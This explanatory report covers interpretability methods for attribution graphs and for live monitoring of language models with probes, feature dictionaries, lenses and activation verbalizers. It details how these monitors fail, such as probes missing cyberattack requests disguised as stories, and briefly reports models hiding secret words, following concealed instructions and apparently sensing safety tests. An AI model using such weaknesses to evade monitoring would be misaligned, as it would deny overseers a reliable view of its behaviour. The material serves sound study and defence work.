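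The graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. A reader needs to know about this suppression to explain why the model answered, but the graph leaves out the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

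### Computing and pruning the graph

Attribution patching needs one backward pass because its only target is the output measure. An attribution graph needs one for every active feature, because each is a target. To save time, the program can start from the output tokens and then always process the unprocessed feature with the most influence found so far, so that the most important part of the graph is ready first.

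Researchers outside Anthropic can build these graphs with an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*. Anthropic says two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed it. Given a model and ready-made transcoders, the library computes the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on the later features and output tokens. Users can annotate the graph in a browser. They can also set features to new values and rerun the model.

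Pruning requires a measure of each node's influence on the output along all paths. The program first drops the signs of the edge weights and rescales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. In the invented example, the edges of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 into "say Austin" become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. If "say Austin" provides 0.6 of the input to the output token "Austin", then the Texas feature has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 along this path. A direct edge from Texas to the output token with a share of 0.1 would raise the total to 0.4. With all these shares in a matrix *A*, the sum over paths of every length is

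*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix, so a single matrix inversion covers all nodes. By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, and then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. Because the signs are gone, a feature that raises the score of "Austin" along one path and lowers it along another gets credit for both, even if its net effect is zero.

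Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. The table gives their results for an acronym-completion prompt. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by influence, that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
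| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The type of transcoder also affects how easy the graph is to read. With ordinary transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the path to features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter graph may be less faithful. The longer one showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the computation.

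### What frozen attention leaves out

The invented example took the attention of 0.5 from "is" to "Dallas" as given. This does little harm in a two-step lookup, where the interesting part is the recall of Texas, but it matters more on prompts where we want to explain the attention itself. One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows with "Sally". The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to features for saying "Sally", but it leaves out the likely reason, that the model attended to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt".

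Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", but did not show how the model recognised the right year. The researchers then manually found three features that appear to mark the correct option, but they could only guess how attention uses them. They write that frozen attention makes many of their graphs "essentially useless".

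A head's attention depends on a score for each pair of positions, the dot product of a query from one position and a key from the other. The query and key are each a linear function of the normalised residual stream at their position, which is a sum of features. The score therefore splits into one term for each pair of features, with one feature from each position. If a hundred features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for that pair of positions. The model may also spread one behaviour over several heads, in which case the terms for any one head may be misleading. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through these feature interactions and adds this information to attribution graphs.

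Another approach is to replace the attention blocks as well. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute called Lorsa, which has thousands of attention heads but uses only a few at a time. Each head writes along a single direction, so an analyst can try to name it like a feature. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents an extension by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that combines Lorsa heads with transcoder features in one graph. Users can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and Neuronpedia has published a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes. However, Lorsa has to be trained for each model and can introduce its own reconstruction errors.

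Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead. They added a gate to every attention connection between two tokens and trained the model to close as many gates as possible while predicting text almost as well as before. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the connections stayed open, and the prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. They then examined which attention heads carry the edges of an attribution graph. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. Over ten graphs, the original model needed 3.4 times as many heads as the retrained one to account for 90% of an edge. The analysis took minutes per graph with the retrained model instead of hours.

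But these graphs explain the retrained model, so they would help someone monitoring a deployed model only if the developer deployed the retrained version. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and the larger OLMo-7B on sequences of 512, both much shorter than many conversations.

### Tracing neurons directly

Neurons leave no reconstruction error, because an MLP block's output is an exact weighted sum of its neurons' activations. Researchers had mostly avoided them because neuron circuits seemed much larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues found that much of the difference arose because earlier comparisons used the MLP block's mixed output. Circuits built from the activations before mixing were about a hundred times smaller, and relevance patching removed the rest of the difference. Arora and colleagues suggest that applying a nonlinear function to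 each neuron separately before mixing makes the model more likely to align concepts with individual neurons. The mixed output has no units that are favored in this way.

They also ran the reverse of the usual faithfulness test, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. With about 200 neurons averaged out, almost none of the subject–verb agreement remained. Neurons still did better than the mixed outputs when the method had no second prompt and used zeros as the comparison, as a live system would probably have to do.

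This shows that neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits, but not that people can understand them as easily. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on automated measures of interpretability and on the quality of the graphs. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison discarded neurons below an activation threshold instead of keeping them all and selecting the important ones by gradient. Neither group tested neurons traced by gradient against cross-layer transcoders on the same model, so the question is still open.

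Neuron graphs can also need many edges, about 100,000 to pass 80% faithfulness on subject–verb agreement. For the Dallas prompt, the researchers traced back from the five most likely output tokens, kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of their combined logits, and excluded 12 neurons by hand. Some of their group names describe the neurons' role in this prompt rather than what the neurons generally respond to. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. The "say Austin" group includes a neuron for words ending in "un". Neuron graphs cannot explain attention any better than transcoder graphs can, because both methods hold attention patterns constant.

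### Why similar features are hard to group

A model rarely has a single feature for the concept an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature was active in only some contexts. A readable graph therefore needs supernodes, which group related features together.

Which features belong together depends on the prompt. When a model has to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to "digital" in different forms and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three because only the word's first letter matters for this task. The differences between them might matter in a text about cameras. The researchers also tried clustering features by their output vectors and by their edges in the graph, but no automatic method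 produced all the groupings they needed.

### ADAG: grouping by inputs and outputs

In ADAG, Arora and colleagues compare neurons by their role in the computation on a set of related prompts. Each neuron has an attribution profile for each prompt, made up of two lists:

input attribution of token *i* = *x*ᵢ · ∂*m*/∂*x*ᵢ

output contribution to token *j* = *m* · ∂*y*ⱼ/∂*m*

Here *m* is the neuron's activation, *x*ᵢ is the embedding of a prompt token and *y*ⱼ is the logit of a possible output token. The first list estimates how much of the activation comes from each prompt token, and the second estimates how much the neuron adds to the logit of each likely output token. Human annotators usually rely on evidence that can miss the influence of distant tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

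ADAG compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their input lists, *p*, and of their output lists, *q*. Both lie between −1 and 1. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

Two neurons with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 get a similarity of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If *q* is negative, the similarity is zero. A neuron that promotes "Austin" should therefore not end up in the same group as one that suppresses it, even if both respond to "Dallas". ADAG averages the similarity over all prompts in which both neurons are part of the circuit.

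Spectral clustering then treats the similarities as a network with strong links between similar neurons. It uses this network to give each neuron *k* coordinates that place strongly linked neurons close together, and sorts the neurons into *k* groups by those coordinates. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% when the researchers clustered the raw profiles with k-means, a standard method. But the groups were not clearly separate. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and far apart, was only 0.19.

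To name each group, a fine-tuned Llama model proposes several descriptions of the inputs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 proposes several descriptions of the outputs. A second model call, the simulator, predicts the profile from one description and the prompts. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real profile. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the best input and output descriptions into a short label.

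The researchers ran ADAG on a dataset of questions like the Dallas one and set *k* to 64 by hand. For the Dallas question, they list 25 of the 64 groups. Many of the labels refer to other places, such as "Las Vegas Nevada" and "Hawaii Hilo", and the researchers describe these groups as weak and hardly affecting the output. The most relevant groups include "capital city first token", "Dallas Texas" and "not[southern capitals]", where "not" marks a group that suppresses its outputs.

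The researchers had earlier separated the "Dallas" and "Texas" neurons by hand, but ADAG put them in one group, "Dallas Texas". This may be because their profiles are similar. If the Texas neurons are active because of the Dallas neurons, both sets trace back to the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", even though one comes before the other in the computation. Readers need this distinction to tell whether the model took two steps. A larger *k* might restore it, but would probably also split other groups that belong together.

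The labels also vary within the paper, which lists group 0 as "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in another, and group 3 as both "not[western southern capitals]" and "not[Arkansas Wisconsin]". The different labels don't change the groups, but they might lead someone reading a live explanation to different conclusions.

People also chose the set of prompts, the tracing threshold and how many edges to draw (the 50 strongest). The set of prompts would be the hardest to settle during a conversation. The formulas work for a single prompt, but the similarity of two neurons is then based on one example. For a second dataset, containing variants of a prompt about medication, the researchers chose 20 groups.

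### Probe prompting: grouping by fixed rules

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use a language model to generate the additional prompts. The model picks out the main concepts of the original prompt and writes four or five short probes about them in a similar form. For the Dallas prompt, the probes included "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The pipeline runs the probes through Gemma 2 2B and records how strongly each feature in the graph responds to each token.

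The probes help when a feature's behaviour on the original prompt is ambiguous. One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on "is", which could mean it detects that word. On the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the pipeline named it "Say (capital)".

Fixed thresholds assign each feature one of four roles:

- A dictionary feature always peaks on the same content word, such as "Texas".
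- A concept feature peaks on several related content words.
- A relationship feature responds weakly to many tokens, with no clear peak.
- A "say X" feature lies in the second half of the network and peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" near a particular content word.

To name a "say X" feature, the pipeline searches up to seven tokens before or after the peak for the content word. It names dictionary and concept features after the content word on which they are most active. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Users can trace each assignment to the threshold that caused it and change it. This is harder when a language model makes the assignments.

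The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, too many to sort comfortably by hand. The pipeline placed 458 of them in eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". It kept "Dallas" and "Texas" separate, as the manual analyses do. A human-annotated graph of the same prompt on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes.

But the clear separation comes partly from the probes. Although "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, three of the five probes include it because the language model that wrote them predicted it would matter. If Gemma had used some other intermediate concept, the probes might not have contained a word for it, and the features would have been named after other words in the probes. The naming rule can also make a feature look more specific than it is. A concept feature for southern states in general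 would be named "Texas" if that was the southern state it responded to most strongly in the probes.

Birardi and Paulo chose the four roles after looking at features in pilot analyses. Clustering the measurements afterwards suggested finer divisions, and they describe the roles as a deliberate simplification. They also set the thresholds, the order in which the rules apply and the seven-token window. They developed the method on state capitals and were concerned that it might fit only that kind of prompt, so they applied it unchanged to questions about books, companies and paintings.

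### Giving the descriptions to a language model

Patel and colleagues wanted the simplest method that would work, so they use neither attribution profiles nor probes. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five passages on which it is active and from the output tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The same model then sorts the descriptions in three passes, each time with the original prompt and the three likeliest next tokens for context:

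1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named supernodes and assigns features to them, leaving out those that seem irrelevant.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds them to existing supernodes, leaves them out or, rarely, creates a new one.
3. It removes irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

At Patel and colleagues' pruning threshold, the Dallas graph has only 42 features, so they all fit into the first pass. The third pass matters more on larger graphs. On 15 graphs that people had also annotated, the third pass reduced the average number of supernodes from 11.1 to 8.3.

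Under the instructions, the model should choose a level of detail that suits the prompt. In the Dallas graph, the states around Texas may share one supernode while Texas has its own. "Say X" features can be grouped only with other "say X" features, and the model should avoid supernodes for punctuation and common function words. These instructions control the grouping, as *k* does in ADAG and the thresholds do in probe prompting. People still decide what counts as a useful group, but they do so through written instructions, which another language model might apply differently. Patel and colleagues tested only GPT-5 mini as the annotator.

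The annotating model does not receive a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges. It could therefore group a Texas feature that is active early, at the word "Dallas", with one that is active late, at "is", even if they do different things. It also works only from descriptions of what features respond to in general. For the acronym prompt, it would learn that three features respond to "digital" and would have to infer from the prompt that the word's first letter matters. On arithmetic prompts, the supernode labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier studies had found.

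GPT-5 mini was presumably also trained on the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Given the prompt and the likely answer, it can work out a sensible two-step explanation and may sort ambiguous features to fit. The explanation would then be plausible because of GPT-5 mini's knowledge, not because of anything inside Gemma. Probe prompting has a similar weakness in the choice of probes. ADAG's grouping doesn't depend on an annotating model's knowledge, although its labels still might.

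### The remaining human choices

| | ADAG | Probe prompting | Language-model annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and units in the main tests | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer transcoder features | Gemma 2 2B, single-layer transcoder features |
| Basis for grouping | Input and output attributions | Responses to the probes | Written descriptions |
| Dallas prompt | 25 of 64 groups listed; Dallas and Texas share one | 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups | 42 features; Texas can be separate from nearby states |
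| Main human choices | Number of groups, set of prompts | Roles, thresholds, instructions for writing probes | Instructions for grouping, choice of annotator |

All three methods also depend on how much of the graph the user keeps before grouping begins. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo started from 1,182 features and Patel and colleagues from 42, although both used the same model. The difference comes partly from their different transcoders and partly from their pruning thresholds. If a step is missing from the finished diagram, the model may never have taken it, or pruning may have removed the features for it.

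## Reading a model's internal state while it generates

Even an automated pipeline has to build an attribution graph, then group and name its parts, before anyone can read it. Other methods read activations directly while the model writes, without tracing a circuit. They show what information an activation contains, but not how the model arrived at it. A probe uses the least compute, adding a few thousand multiplications per token. The methods that use the most have a second language model write several hundred tokens about a single activation.

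### Probes for one chosen property

A linear probe turns an activation into a single score:

score = sigmoid(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the activation at one layer and token position, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), converts any number *x* to a value between 0 and 1, so a sum of 2 becomes a score of 0.88. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples, such as activations on real names and on invented ones.

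A probe uses an activation that the model has already computed. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries, so the probe adds 4,096 multiplications and as many additions for each token, compared with the roughly 8 billion multiplications the model performs.

A probe with a high score can detect a property, such as a name being made up, without explaining how or why the model produced it. Fitting can find a direction that separates the two sets of examples even if the model's later layers don't use it. The direction may also track something that accompanies the property, such as unusual spelling in invented names. And a probe can't find a property for which nobody has collected examples.

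Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They chose entities because each occupies definite tokens, whereas a whole claim can't be checked until the sentence ends. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the entities, using web search to check each one. A human annotator agreed with its labels for 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

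Often only part of a false entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits. Late in training, the probe therefore has to give a high score to only one token of a false entity, but a low score to every token of a true one. Obeso and colleagues also tested a version with adapters, small trainable additions to the layers before the probe. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the probability that a hallucinated entity scores higher than a correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

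| Test | AUC: semantic entropy | AUC: linear probe | AUC: probe with adapters | Caught at 10% false alarms (linear / adapters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% / 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% / 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% / 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% / 65% |

The researchers did not train the probes on the medical or mathematics test sets, and the probes did about as well on the medical answers as on the factual ones. Probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones. Those trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind on long ones, however many short examples the researchers added.

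These figures are still too low for many uses. If a reply contains 90 real entities and 10 invented ones, a probe with adapters would catch about seven of the invented ones and also flag nine real ones. In another experiment with short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model and had it output "I don't know" whenever a score crossed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct answers. The method can also miss false statements about real entities, such as one that credits a real author with someone else's book. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network and reports a significant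 improvement.

One result suggests that these probes depend less on the generating model's internal state than they appear to. A probe trained on one model also detected hallucinations in text that other models had generated, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The model reading the text has no access to the generating model's activations, so its probe must rely on the text and on information stored in the reading model. Much of what a hallucination probe detects may therefore be the implausibility of the text rather than the generating model's uncertainty. The probe is just as useful for flagging hallucinations either way, but it is weaker evidence about the generating model's internal state.

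### Probes on long and disguised inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) shows what happens when a probe's inputs differ from its training data. The researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt needs a single score, which is usually the average over all tokens. But if ten tokens score 1 and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score 0, the average is about 0.00001. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but in a very long prompt some harmless token is likely to score high by chance. As a compromise, the researchers took weighted averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and used the highest one.

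| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
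| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers trained these probes without long prompts or disguised attacks. Windows almost completely solved the problem with long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar results, but at 22 times the training cost. Windows helped little with disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each request as a story. The windowed probe missed 42% of these, twice as many as the full language model did.

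Kramár and colleagues also combine all the error rates into one weighted figure, which is 2.6% for the windowed probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Its figure is low even though it misses so many attacks, because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting may be right for a service with few attackers, but the resulting figure is a poor guide to how the probe performs against a determined attacker.

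Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using the language model every time, although the error bars are wide. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the language model. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. These probes monitor the user's request, and the researchers leave probes on the model's own output for future work.

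### Live display of labelled features

A probe detects one property, while an SAE can detect thousands at once. For each token, the software runs the SAE's encoder, which computes the features, and looks up stored labels for the few that are active. With 32,768 features and activations of 4,096 entries, the encoder takes about 134 million multiplications, less than 2% of what Llama 3.1 8B itself does for the token.

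Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of this size for that model in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Its training objective differs from an SAE's, but it computes features in much the same way. It keeps 16 features active per token, and an automated pipeline wrote descriptions for all 32,768 features. A live display would therefore show 16 short descriptions next to each new token.

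Such labels can be hard to use even when they are accurate. In one example, a hidden instruction implied that the user was male, and the user asked about the warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The features relevant to the model's assumption about the user's gender had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which was in the message. Someone watching the display would have to guess that the two labels together meant "male".

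The fast encoder may also fail on unusual inputs. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from known concepts and held some combinations of concepts back from training. SAEs often identified the wrong concepts when these combinations appeared. Replacing the encoder with a slow search for each input did not help when the search used the SAE's learned directions, but the same search was almost perfect with the true directions. The SAEs had therefore learned the wrong directions.

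Linear probes have a related problem. According to theory cited by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, if a model can represent a million concepts and 100 are active, a nonlinear method can recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, but a linear method needs about 20,000. Activations usually have a few thousand. A probe can still work well on text like its training data, where the same concepts tend to occur together, but fail on a new combination. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because unusual inputs are often the ones that matter most.

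### Lenses: activations as lists of words

A lens translates an activation into tokens from the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to write labels. The oldest version is the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer. It normalises the residual stream *h* at that layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W*ᵤ, which normally turns the final state into logits:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*))

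The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the highest-ranked tokens are the readout. The method assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same way as the final layer. Early layers don't, and their readouts are usually unintelligible.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how each layer's representation carries forward to the last. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* would change the final layer at position *t*′, where *t*′ is the same position or a later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which they average over positions and a thousand prompts:

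*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ℓ *h*))

Attribution patching uses gradients from the prompt it explains, whereas the J-lens averages out whatever is particular to one prompt. The lens therefore shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", although the model had not written that it suspected a test. Neuronpedia offers the lens for open models. In its demonstration, Qwen is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and answers without writing "spider".

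For the full vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B, about 128,000 tokens, the J-lens would need roughly 540 million multiplications per layer and token, four times as many as the 32,768-feature dictionary. An operator can avoid most of this work by multiplying *W*ᵤ by *J*ℓ in advance and keeping only the rows for words of interest. Each row works much like the *w* of a probe, except that its weights come from the model's gradients instead of labelled examples. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis, found that monitoring with a small set of words adds almost no overhead during generation.

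The J-lens outputs single tokens, so it has no entry for a concept that takes several. Its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the part of the activation that it reads. Even a clear readout is only a list of words, which doesn't show how they relate. Anthropic found "secretly" and "trick" in the readout of a model trained to write malicious code, but the same words could appear in a model that had noticed someone else's trick. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* classes the J-lens as a method for finding a model's variables rather than the algorithm that computes them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the readout to phrases. Its method generates candidate phrases from the source text and a clue to the first token, derives a direction for each phrase, and ranks the phrases by how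 well they match the activation.

### Asking a second model about an activation

Activation verbalizers produce sentences, which can express who is tricking whom. They do this with a language model that takes activations as input. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software rescales an activation *v* from the original model to the length of the oracle's own activation *h* and adds it:

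*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle receives activations from a conversation that followed a hidden instruction and answers questions about that instruction. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, it receives activations from a passage and predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after them.

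The hardest test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test in which a model followed a concealed instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. Oracles therefore extract information that other tools miss, but they still usually get the secret word wrong.

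Secret words make a good test because they don't appear in the text. Otherwise, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, and its answer is then no evidence of what the original model had concluded. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording moved scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a particular answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

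Predictive Concept Decoders, the source of the labelled dictionary above, make the answers easier to check. An encoder reduces each activation *a* to its 16 strongest concepts:

*a*′ = *W*₂ · TopK(*W*₁*a* + *b*)

TopK sets all but the 16 largest entries to zero, and *W*₂ converts the result into a vector, *a*′, for the decoder, which is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with adapters. The decoder receives *a*′ and the question but not the activation itself, and the encoder does not receive the question. Users can therefore trace any answer back to a short list of concepts.

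Huang and colleagues first train both the encoder and the decoder on ordinary web text. Llama reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses its activations on the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's job. On gender and age, which they had held out, a decoder with enough pretraining did about as well as one that read the full activations.

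In one case, Llama refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability as the reason. Concepts labeled as relating to liability were active, so the decoder had a basis for its answer, but this doesn't show that liability caused the refusal. Training rewards the decoder for predicting text, and a concept can help with that even if it played no part in the decision.

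### Natural language autoencoders

Both of these verbalizers need questions with known answers for at least part of their training. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, don't. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to recover the activation. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error:

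loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass back through a choice of words. For the open models, the researchers sample several descriptions of the same activation and make the more successful ones more likely. They report quality as the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the fraction is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

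The loss does not require readable text, and in some early runs the text drifted into gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The summaries alone explain 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80% for three Claude models. The descriptions thus take their form from another model's guesses about what happens inside a language model.

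Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a reply would take hundreds of times as much text as the reply. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public interface for Llama 70B and Gemma 27B, lets users choose which tokens to describe. Neuronpedia warns that the explanations can be wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) average activations over as many as 256 tokens to reduce the amount of text generated. Averaging helped to reveal that a model had made up a result, because signs of this were visible throughout the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to recover, because they appeared mainly at the start of the reply. The best number of tokens to average therefore depends on what the user is looking for, which the user may not know.

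### Accurate reconstruction with false descriptions

The simplest way an NLA could reconstruct well without meaningful descriptions is a private code, with the verbalizer encoding information in word order or punctuation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the text. The verbalizer could also copy out the original passage. The descriptions do sometimes quote it, but they are too short to contain all of it.

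False details in an NLA's output are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean history, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The name may have helped the reconstructor because it pointed to Korean historical records. General claims about the theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently contain many errors and still identify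 its activation well.

These percentages overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, because a correct claim about what the model is about to write counts as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it. The trend is stronger evidence than the percentages. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, an index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat for the Claude models. The two groups used different models and judges, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

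Lek and colleagues also show that the loss can fail to reward a true statement. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the error remains 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor use the description to remove noise from a corrupted activation, which does reward "horizontal". It kept much of the gain in usefulness, with a smaller rise in unsupported claims.

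Bazzani and Mossing instead added a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became more accurate, but they became vague and full of hedges when the researchers used the judge throughout training. The judge can only check claims against the text, so it cannot check claims about what the model intends or suspects, and those claims are the main reason for using an NLA.

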